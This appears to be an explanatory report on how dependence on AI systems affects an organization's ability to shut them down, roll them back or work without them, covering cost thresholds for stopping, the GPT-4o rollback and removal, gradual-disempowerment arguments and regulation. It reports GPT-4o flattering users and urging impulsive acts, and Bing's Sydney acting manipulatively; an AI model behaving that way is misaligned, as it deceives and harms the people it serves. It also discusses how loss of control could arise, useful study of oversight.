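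Before rebuilding a capability, an organization should check whether it still needs what that capability produced. In the B61 bomb programme, the NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a new plastic because the old one did not work under certain conditions. GAO found that the military no longer used the bomb in some of the conditions the NNSA was testing for. Once the military dropped the outdated requirement, the NNSA could use the old plastic again.

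An organization can usually give up a capability if its service could continue without that capability or someone else could supply it in time. But it should keep whatever its staff need to check work they are still responsible for. AccComp's accountants could safely forget how to do the calculations by hand, because a spreadsheet can do them. They still needed to know that someone had to track the gap between the accounts and the tax figures, because they were legally responsible for the reports.

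## How does dependence affect the ability to shut down or roll back an AI system?

An organization that can no longer work without an AI system can usually still switch it off. People need the technical power to stop the system, the authority to give the order and the willingness to accept the consequences. In the insurance example, York's manager has the power and the authority, but may leave a suspect tool running because 250 patients a day would get no answer in time without it.

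An engineer can test the technical power to shut down an AI system by cutting off its access and checking that its activity stops. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one copy may not be enough if other copies are running, or if people and software have already acted on its output. The authority to shut the system down depends on contracts and job descriptions, which a lawyer can review. The organization's willingness to do so depends largely on what it would lose, and a removal test measures that loss.

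An organization also has to stay willing to keep the system off. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, treats keeping a system off as a separate ability from stopping it, because pressure to restart can build up afterwards. Kim's data link frequent AI use to emotional attachment among 301 American adults and 234 students in Singapore, none of whom had to decide whether to restart a system. The distinction is still useful because an organization may be able to work without a system only briefly. The claims office can go three days without its tool before any case is late, so its manager could safely stop the tool for an afternoon but could not keep it off for the month that a repair might take.

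### When is stopping worth the cost?

Suppose a company suspects a fault in its AI system. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the harm it would cause, and D the cost of a shutdown, including the harm to customers who lose the service. If the company keeps the system running, its expected loss is p × H. If it shuts the system down and this prevents all the harm, it loses D whether or not the fault was real. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when

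p × H > D, or p > D / H

If H is $100 million and D is $2 million, the company should stop the system once the probability of a fault exceeds 2%. If it then lays off the staff who could have taken over, D might rise to $30 million, which would raise the threshold to 30%. A 10% chance of a fault would justify stopping before the layoffs but not after them, even though the fault would do just as much damage.

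This matters most for early warnings, which are usually uncertain. Suppose engineers initially think a fault is 1% likely and check for it once a week. A bad result is three times as likely if the fault exists, so each one triples the odds that it does. The fault would cause $10 million of harm a week for ten weeks, so there is less harm left to prevent each week.

| Bad results so far | Probability of a fault | Harm still preventable | Threshold if stopping costs $2 million | Threshold if stopping costs $30 million |
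|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | $100 million | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | $90 million | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 21.4% | $80 million | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 45.0% | $70 million | 2.9% | 42.9% |

A company that can stop for $2 million does so after the first bad result. A company that would lose $30 million waits for the fourth, three weeks later, and by then a real fault has done $30 million of harm. If the engineers check only every two weeks, the second company never stops. By the fifth bad result the fault is 71% likely, but only $20 million of harm is left to prevent, which is less than a shutdown costs. (The rule compares stopping now with never stopping. If checks are quick and harm builds slowly, it can be worth waiting for one more result.)

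The company can act earlier if it can turn off only part of the system. Suppose turning it off for the riskiest tenth of cases would cost $3 million and prevent $60 million of the harm. This is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 5%. Turning off the rest would cost another $27 million and prevent another $40 million, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above 67.5%. With this option, the company should act much sooner but require stronger evidence before it turns off everything. However, it needs to know which cases are the riskiest, and it may not have that information early on.

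Now suppose the company would still pay the full $30 million for a shutdown but would bear only $40 million of the harm, with the other $60 million falling on its customers. It would then have a financial reason to stop only if the probability of a fault were above 75%, compared with 30% when everyone's losses are counted. If its share of the harm were below $30 million, it would have no financial reason to stop even if it were certain of the fault. A regulator may have the opposite bias. If the public would blame it for a disaster but not for a queue, it might order a shutdown when the probability is only 5%, and stopping would be expected to do more damage than it prevents. People may therefore disagree about a shutdown even when they agree on how likely the fault is.

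Managers often have to guess D, the cost of stopping the system. If a manager believes that stopping would cost $30 million and a planned outage lowers the estimate to $10 million, the threshold falls from 30% to 10%, and a warning the manager would have ignored may now justify stopping. The test may also show that stopping would cost more than anyone thought, which is much better to learn before there is a fault to worry about.

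### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback usually costs less than shutdown because the service continues. But it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, is still available and works with the surrounding software. Let R be the cost of the rollback and q the probability that the earlier version is free of the fault. Rollback is worthwhile when p > R / (q × H). If R is $3 million and H is $100 million, the threshold is about 3% when q is 90%. When q is 10%, the threshold rises to 30%, which is no lower than the threshold for a full shutdown.

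A company can estimate q if it knows where the fault came from. A fault introduced by last week's update is probably absent from last month's version, but one from the original training data may be in every version.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a favourable case for rollback. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

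By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Users had had the update for only a few days, so few can have built anything that depended on it. The older version was clearly better, though not faultless, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time.

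OpenAI had also been warned before the release, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It went ahead because the automated tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Dependence can't explain the mistake, because nobody relied on the update yet and holding it back would have caused little disruption. A low threshold doesn't help if the people in charge don't count a vague warning as evidence.

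Rollback becomes harder with time, partly because suppliers delete old versions. Until February 17, 2026, OpenAI let customers' software call the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which was updated regularly. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the newest fixed version still offered in August dated from November 2024. A firm that had tuned its software to a later version could not return to that version.

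### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o itself. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025, and users began protesting within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. On August 12 he wrote that all paying users had it again and would get plenty of notice before any future retirement (Willison, 2025). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that users "depended on in their workflows".

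*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o in the first days of the protest. It found that 27% of the posts described an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, while only about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they help explain why protesters were upset but don't show how most users felt.

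OpenAI could do without GPT-4o because it had a newer model to offer the same customers. Removing GPT-4o mainly angered subscribers, and their protests were enough to reverse the decision within days. OpenAI had little reason to resist, because it had removed the model as part of a product launch and not in an emergency. But according to Wu, OpenAI had also listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It therefore restored a model that it considered worse for some users' wellbeing.

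*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that emotional attachment shortens the time in which a supplier or regulator can effectively control a model, and recommends gradual changes with a period when both models are available. OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o was closer to this. OpenAI made newer models warmer and more adjustable, announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and withdrew it from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, OpenAI (2026) reported, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. The share was higher among those who had the choice, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

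Users' attachment delayed the removal by six months but did not prevent it. Such a delay is acceptable if the supplier can tolerate the model's flaws in the meantime, but it could be far too long if a flaw were dangerous.

### From Wiener to gradual disempowerment

The argument that people depend on machines too much to give them up is older than computers. Samuel Butler made it in *Darwin among the Machines* in 1863. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had helped found the study of control systems, took Butler's warnings about machines seriously in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) but gave a different reason for concern. He disputed the common assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He argued that a machine may work too fast for its operators to follow, so they may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". His example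 was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped production at any time and would have gained by doing so, but lacked the information to see this. Wiener's concern was therefore with estimating p, not with the size of D.

Forty years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired*, returned to the argument from dependence. In it, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted a long passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy discovered only after reading the passage that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning.

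In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. They never decide to give the machines power, nor do the machines seize it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for anyone to make without the machines, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Under the rule, D has grown as large as any harm the machines could do, so the threshold has reached 100%.

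Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* how this might happen and why it would be hard to undo. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People in these roles can strike, protest or refuse orders, but they lose that leverage if AI takes over the roles.

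Competition would drive the change. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. One institution also couldn't easily rescue another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and used the money to support everyone else, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future even if no AI system deliberately seized power.

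Sienicki and Sienicki argued in October 2026 that the lack of a workable alternative can make an AI system harder to stop, but not that it inevitably does. They also require separate evidence for each step towards a catastrophe, including evidence that people would have no realistic way to recover.

The full argument needs at least five premises, and the evidence for the first three is much better than for the last two.

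| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People hand more work to AI as it improves | Strong, especially in programming |
| They lose the ability to do that work without it | Some well-documented cases, but no measure of how common they are |
| The cost of stopping deters people who have the authority to stop | Follows from the decision rule, with a few real examples |
| Losses in different institutions make each other worse | Theory and historical comparisons |
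| Nobody can reverse the result | None, and some organizations have recovered |

The Pentagon is the best example for the third premise. It kept using Claude for months after declaring Claude's maker a supply-chain risk, and it allowed exemptions where it had no alternative. The example is imperfect because the declaration came out of a contract dispute, and officials may not have believed Claude was dangerous to use.

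To support the fourth premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) model how the cheapest and fastest decision-maker attracts more work and other processes adapt to it, which attracts still more work to it. They derive this from assumptions and don't test it on real organizations. The fifth premise is the hardest to support, because AccComp's accountants were regaining their skills about two years after losing their software, and the US nuclear agency eventually made Fogbank again. A whole society might find it harder to recover, but this is a forecast.

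In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no real opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, which can slow or reverse a trend. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that companies enriched by AI could weaken the resistance by using their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The protest over GPT-4o partly supports both views. Ordinary users organized quickly and made a powerful company change course, as Jedlička would expect, but they did so to keep an AI model.

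### Electricity, rival suppliers and careless removal

A high D matters only if someone might one day have good reason to stop the system, which requires a serious fault that is hard to fix while the system runs. Electricity gives a good reason not to treat dependence as a danger in itself. Modern societies can't do without it, but few people regard this as a loss of control. Engineers can cut the power to one street, hospitals have generators, and everyone notices when the supply fails. A model that decides on loans or reads medical files, however, could give slightly bad advice for a year before anyone noticed. The comparison with electricity therefore works for AI tools whose mistakes are small or obvious, but is much weaker for systems whose decisions have serious consequences and are hard to check.

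Competition between suppliers also reduces dependence on any one model. The Pentagon replaced Claude in months, and a well-prepared company might switch models in hours. If a fault affects only one supplier's model, a company can switch to another and keep its service running.

But switching achieves nothing if every available model has the same fault. In the formula for rollback, q is then zero, so the change isn't justified however likely a fault is. Models can share faults because their developers use similar methods and data. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. People could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. Sydney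 did little damage, but a less conspicuous fault could spread in the same way.

A shared fault is also harder to find, because a company that checks one model's answers against another's will see them agree. If many organizations have to stop at once, D rises for each of them because they are all trying to hire the same temporary staff. A shared fault is presumably rarer than one in a single model, so an organization may reasonably accept slower service when it happens. But if it has only rehearsed switching between models, it doesn't know how slow that service would be.

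The most practical objection is that careless removal can do harm. York's patients would suffer if the manager turned off the tool at the first rumour of a fault. Shu and Wei count shutting down critical infrastructure and using force among the decisions that are very hard to reverse. The objection is correct, and the rule allows for it because D includes harm to the people who lose the service. If D is high, leaving a suspect system on can be the right decision. But a hospital that has to keep using a suspect system because patients would die without it has a very strong reason to prepare a fallback before the next warning. It could justify staying dependent only if the fallback would cost more than it was likely to save.

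### AI developers

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI was writing much of the company's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next generation of models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said its team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret test results.

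These statements are about use and value, but judging dependence requires asking what a developer owes to others. Missing a research target harms mainly the developer, but customers rely on the developer to keep its models running, fix security flaws and find out quickly whether a model is dangerous. The developer depends on a model if its engineers could no longer do these jobs in time without that model.

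Suppose a developer suspects a fault in the model that its engineers use every day. The developer owns the model and can withdraw it, but this would slow the engineers down just when they need to investigate. If they keep using the model to look for its own fault, they may miss whatever it misses. They could go back to an older model, but it may share the fault, and a rollback does not undo the work that the newer model has already done. If the newer model wrote 10,000 code changes in the past month and an engineer can carefully review 20 a day, 25 engineers would need four working weeks to check them all.

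The developer also has a financial reason to wait, because acting would mean losing sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. As in the earlier example, its threshold for acting could be far higher than the right one for society.

AI developers may be better prepared than most of their customers to work without a particular model. Many of their engineers wrote code unaided until recently, and they usually have several of their own models to fall back on. No developer appears to have published a removal test of its own security or safety work. A developer could start small by asking the team that investigates suspected faults to spend a week on an old case without using the model in question or any related model.

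## What keeps an AI system removable, and what do the rules require?

A law can require an organization to be able to stop its AI system, or to be able to carry on without it. York's insurance office could easily meet the first requirement but not the second. Its manager can turn the tool off at any moment, but 250 patients a day would then get no answer by the evening. Laws written for AI mostly deal with stopping. The duty to carry on comes mainly from rules that cover all technology at banks, insurers and other financial firms.

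Shelby points out that an AI system can be accurate, fair, well documented and closely supervised, as AI laws require, even when the firm using it has no way to replace it. Firms often have different departments check models for bias and error and plan for outages, so the people who check the models may never tell the people who plan for outages which services use them.

### Duties to keep a service running

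Banks, insurers and other large financial firms in the United Kingdom must name their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and record the people, technology and suppliers each service needs. They must then test whether they could stay within the tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. The Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook suggests scenarios such as the loss of a supplier, of key staff or of the underlying technology. Firms had until March 2025 to get ready. The rules apply to AI as to any other technology.

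For the claims office, one such scenario would be losing its model supplier for five days. By the earlier calculation, some cases would be late by the end of the fourth day, so the office would have to hire people, connect a second supplier or find some other fallback, even if its tool had never failed.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to withstand, respond to and recover from technology disruptions (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*). Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function (European Union, 2022). The strategy must allow for the supplier failing and for its quality deteriorating, as when an AI model gets worse without going down.

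Codekeeper's *What you need to build for your DORA Article 28 exit strategy* explains that the exit plan must be comprehensive, documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed. A firm could satisfy this rule by rehearsing a switch from one language model to another, but that would not prepare it to work without any. DORA also leaves firms and their supervisors to judge how much testing is sufficient.

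Supplier failures are common enough to justify such planning. Outside suppliers accounted for about a third of technology failures in the first annual report on incidents under DORA, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

### Have regulators designated any AI suppliers?

A single bank can't see how many other banks rely on its supplier. The UK Treasury can therefore designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury generally acts on regulators' recommendations, considers how many and what types of firms the supplier serves, and expects to designate only a few suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. According to the UK government's *UK financial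 system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can also demand information from these suppliers and enforce rules made specifically for them.

By late 2026 the Treasury had not designated OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops AI models as a critical third party. Its first four designations, on July 13, were the cloud computing units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers (FIN, 2026, *Government announces first critical third party designations*).

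The four cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so some of the AI that banks use may come under supervision indirectly. But regulators supervise only the services they consider systemic, and the Treasury has not specified in its announcements whether those services include AI models.

The EU has a similar system under DORA. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical technology suppliers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft units but not OpenAI or Anthropic. One criterion was how easily firms could replace each supplier's services, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The supervisors are supposed to update the list every year, but no newer version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

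UK financial firms use third-party AI in some of their most important work. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found it in 53% of high-materiality systems. The figure does not show how many of those systems the firms could run without the AI.

Designating an AI developer as a critical third party could make its outages rarer and shorter, but would not give its customers staff who can work without its systems. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning. Better reliability could even weaken customers' fallbacks if they stopped practising them because the supplier rarely failed. Google's engineers had this problem with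 Chubby. Designation also wouldn't have protected anyone from the government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

### Duties to be able to stop an AI system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can borrow money. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, and ignore or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority.

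Neither article requires the organization to keep enough people to do the work while the system is off. The idea of a safe state works well for a robot arm, which is usually harmless once it stops moving. A claims tool also does no further damage once it stops, but patients waiting for decisions may be harmed by the delay. An organization with York's staffing could therefore comply with both articles and still be unwilling to switch the system off.

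These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). Shelby warns financial firms not to wait until then to plan for losing their AI systems, because the rules on keeping services running already apply.

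The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers more of the problem in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). It recommends that organizations decide in advance who will override, disconnect or deactivate an AI system that does not perform as intended. It also recommends considering workable alternatives without AI and preparing for failures of high-risk AI from outside suppliers. Liu and colleagues highlight the framework's provisions on recovery and on people's ability to appeal decisions. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests having backup systems and checking what else a shutdown would affect. But the framework and playbook are voluntary, and NIST sets no minimum level of service.

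California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to be able to promptly stop training and shut down every copy under their control. When ordering a shutdown, a developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

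This clause recognized that stopping an AI system can be dangerous, but it made the developer responsible for considering the danger, though the developer was the company least able to judge it. A developer may know that a water company uses its model but not whether the model drafts press releases or schedules the pumps. The clause also did not require the water company to prepare for a shutdown, so a developer could have taken the disruption into account and still found that it had no good option.

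Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Size and cost are also poor measures of how much an organization depends on a model. A hospital may be unable to work without a small model that runs its only system for allocating beds, but able to work without a much larger one that helps staff write emails. California's later law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but has no full-shutdown clause.

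### AI in industrial plants

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails, and advise companies to train staff to keep those skills. They want plants to have failsafe procedures and emergency plans that cover AI failures. They also strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

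This guidance covers both the power to stop the AI and the ability to run the plant afterwards. But it is voluntary and sets no target for how long or how well a plant should be able to run without AI. A proposal for chemical plants would require each plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits.

Some plants already give AI direct control. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Such plants keep conventional safety equipment, which shuts valves within seconds if the pressure or temperature gets too high, whatever the AI does. The proposal is about what happens next, when people have to run the plant using only ordinary controls. The safety equipment may work perfectly even if the operators no longer know the normal settings.

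Under the proposal, operators would switch the AI off, or let it only give advice, if its data or behaviour looked abnormal, the plant neared a safety limit, or an experienced person thought something was wrong. The operator at the controls could do this without waiting for the AI team, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off. The plant would also set a target time for regaining stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, and measure the actual time in drills. After a fault, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people ran the plant and compared its advice with their own decisions.

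This gives operators clear authority and managers a result they can check. However, no plant appears to have tested the whole scheme, and the evidence that chemical operators lose skill comes mostly from comparisons with other industries. The 72-hour period is also a round number that may not suit every site. A plant that can safely stop production for a week may not need to run without AI at all, while a water company may need to do so for much longer than 72 hours.

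### What each measure protects

A fallback can fail for want of skill, people, knowledge or a replacement tool, and no single measure prevents all of these.

| Measure | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled unaided work | Skill, and a record of each person's speed and errors | There may be too few people |
| Staffing reserve | The amount of work people can do by hand | The extra staff may lose their skill too |
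| Written procedures, old software and clean records | Knowledge when experienced staff leave | Nobody may have written down what matters |
| Interchangeable suppliers | The service when one model or supplier fails | A ban or fault may affect all the models |
| Limits on what AI does | Practice for staff, and a smaller job to take back | The organization gives up some of AI's benefits |
| Rehearsed exit | A realistic figure for the time a switch takes | The figure goes out of date as work changes |

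Combining measures can reduce the number of staff needed. To get through a five-day outage with no late cases, the claims office needs 100 people if each clears 6 cases a day by hand, but only 75 if practice brings the rate back to 8.

The additional staff also give the office time to practise. Its 75 people could decide about 370 of each day's 1,000 cases by hand, at 8 cases per person, and the rest with the tool without falling behind. The office would then have a trained reserve that practises every day, but it would pay 25 more salaries than it needs while the tool works.

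An office that can't afford this could ask staff to record their own decisions on some cases before they see the AI's draft. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar exercise for training. They cite an experiment with 199 people in which screens designed to make users think about the AI's recommendations reduced overreliance. Users liked these screens less, so a manager who chooses software by what staff like may well reject them.

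Organizations can also limit what they hand over to AI. The claims office could use AI to find the relevant page of a medical file but leave the decision to a person. Staff would work more slowly than if the AI drafted the decision, but they would keep practising the judgement they would need in an outage. Managers should avoid promising customers a speed or volume that the organization could not deliver without the AI.

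An organization can decide to restore an old skill, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation. The Naval Academy dropped its formal course in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation (GPS) had become routine, and brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or attack the satellites. An officer uses a sextant to measure the angles between two or more stars and the horizon, then works out the ship's position from those angles, the exact time and a set of tables.

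A sextant can place a ship to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to steer through a narrow channel in fog. GPS can place it to within metres, so a sextant is only a partial replacement. But a sextant needs no satellites or radio signals, so whatever disables GPS is unlikely to disable the sextant too.

The Navy could bring the skill back fairly easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and the tables and instruments still existed. The makers of Fogbank had no such help. But the studies of airline pilots suggest that navigation is one of the skills people forget without practice, so a crew that relies on the sextant has to use it regularly.

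### When is a fallback worth its cost?

A fallback is worth its cost when

yearly cost < chance of losing the AI system in a year × loss avoided

The company in the earlier example could stop its AI system for $2 million before it laid off the staff who could take over, and for $30 million afterwards. Suppose that keeping those staff would cost $1 million a year, and that a supplier's failure would do the same damage as a deliberate shutdown. The staff would then save the company $28 million whenever it lost the system. If the chance of losing it is 2% a year, keeping the staff is worth $560,000 a year, which is less than they cost. On this calculation, the company should lay them off unless it expects to lose the system more than once in 28 years.

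But the calculation leaves out the value of being able to stop a faulty system. After a warning, the company should choose the smaller of two losses: p × H (the expected harm) if it keeps the system running, or D (the cost of a shutdown) if it stops. The fallback therefore saves

the smaller of (p × H) and (D without the fallback) − the smaller of (p × H) and (D with the fallback)

If the fault would do $100 million of harm, the saving depends on how strong the warning is.

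| Probability of a fault | Best choice without the fallback | Best choice with the fallback | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep running, expect to lose $1 million | Keep running, expect to lose $1 million | $0 |
| 5% | Keep running, expect to lose $5 million | Stop, lose $2 million | $3 million |
| 20% | Keep running, expect to lose $20 million | Stop, lose $2 million | $18 million |
| 50% | Stop, lose $30 million | Stop, lose $2 million | $28 million |

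Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a warning that puts the probability of a fault at 20%. Being able to act on that warning is worth 5% of $18 million, or $900,000 a year. Adding the $560,000 brings the fallback's value to $1.46 million a year, well above its cost. The company should now keep the staff even if it expects to lose its supplier only once in 280 years.

These figures assume that the fallback works. If it fails half the time, a shutdown costs $16 million on average, and the fallback is worth only $480,000 a year. If drills costing $100,000 a year raise its chance of working to 90%, its value rises to about $1.26 million, which is more than the $1.1 million combined cost of the fallback and the drills. Regular drills can therefore make a fallback worth its cost when it otherwise would not be.

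Companies will have trouble estimating some of these numbers, especially the chance of a fault that nobody has seen before. Planned outages can improve the estimate of D. The company can also calculate how likely a loss or warning would have to be for the fallback to be worth its cost. If the answer is once in 280 years, the company doesn't need a precise forecast.

### Why one company may spend too little

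Suppose, as before, that the company would bear $40 million of the harm from a fault and its customers the other $60 million. If a warning has a 20% probability of being right, the company's expected loss from ignoring it is $8 million. Being able to stop for $2 million therefore saves the company $6 million, which is worth $300,000 a year if the chance of such a warning is 5% a year. Adding the $560,000 for supplier failures gives $860,000. The company would lose $140,000 a year by paying $1 million a year for the fallback, although the company and its customers together would gain $460,000 a year.

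A government could correct this by making the company compensate its customers in full, or by requiring a fallback. Compensation leaves the company free to find the cheapest solution, but it works poorly if customers can't prove what caused their loss or if the company would go bankrupt before paying. Requiring a fallback avoids both problems, but requiring one for every AI system would be wasteful. If the same fallback cost $2 million a year, for example, it would cost more than it was worth, even counting everyone's losses.

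The case for rules is stronger when many firms rely on the same supplier, because they would all need their fallbacks at once if it failed. Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns in the FCA announcement that one failure at such a supplier "can reverberate across the financial system". A bank that can keep making payments also protects the businesses and banks waiting for the money, but they don't pay for its fallback.

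### When people can't take over

In some jobs, no number of trained people could replace the AI. A bank may have a fraction of a second to decide whether a card payment looks fraudulent, and it may handle thousands of payments every second. Without the AI, it could still offer a reduced service, such as approving small payments automatically and holding large ones until a person has checked them. Some fraud would get through and some customers would have to wait, but people could still buy food. The bank should work out the limits in advance, because staff will have little time to do so when the system fails.

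An organization can also keep a fallback that works differently from the AI system. If a firm has replaced its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model, Shelby suggests keeping a set of rules up to date as a backup. Rules may catch less fraud, but they don't depend on the model's supplier and are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the model. The Airbus A320 similarly has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software from different teams, so that one mistake is unlikely to disable both. Backing up one language model with another gives less protection, because both may have the same faults.

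People may also be able to do the work, but less safely than the AI. A hospital whose doctors miss more cancers without AI would harm patients if it switched the system off just to give the doctors practice. Doctors can instead record their own opinion of each scan before they see the AI's, or practise on old scans with known results. If the system fails, the hospital can send urgent scans elsewhere and postpone the rest. An unaided doctor may still be much better than no examination, so the AI's better performance doesn't justify having no human fallback.

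If the organization can't tolerate a reduced service and has no other system to fall back on, it should consider using AI for only part of the task, or not at all. But refusing also means losing the system's benefits. For example, an AI system might prevent 40 deaths a year in a hospital but have a 5% chance each year of a failure that causes 200 deaths. Failures would cause 10 deaths a year on average, so adopting the system would save a net 30 lives a year. If the chance of failure were 25%, failures would cause 50 deaths a year on average, and the hospital should refuse the system.

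The hospital needs to make this comparison before it adopts the system. If it finds out about the 25% only after the doctors who could work unaided have left, it may have to keep using a system it should never have adopted while it trains new doctors.
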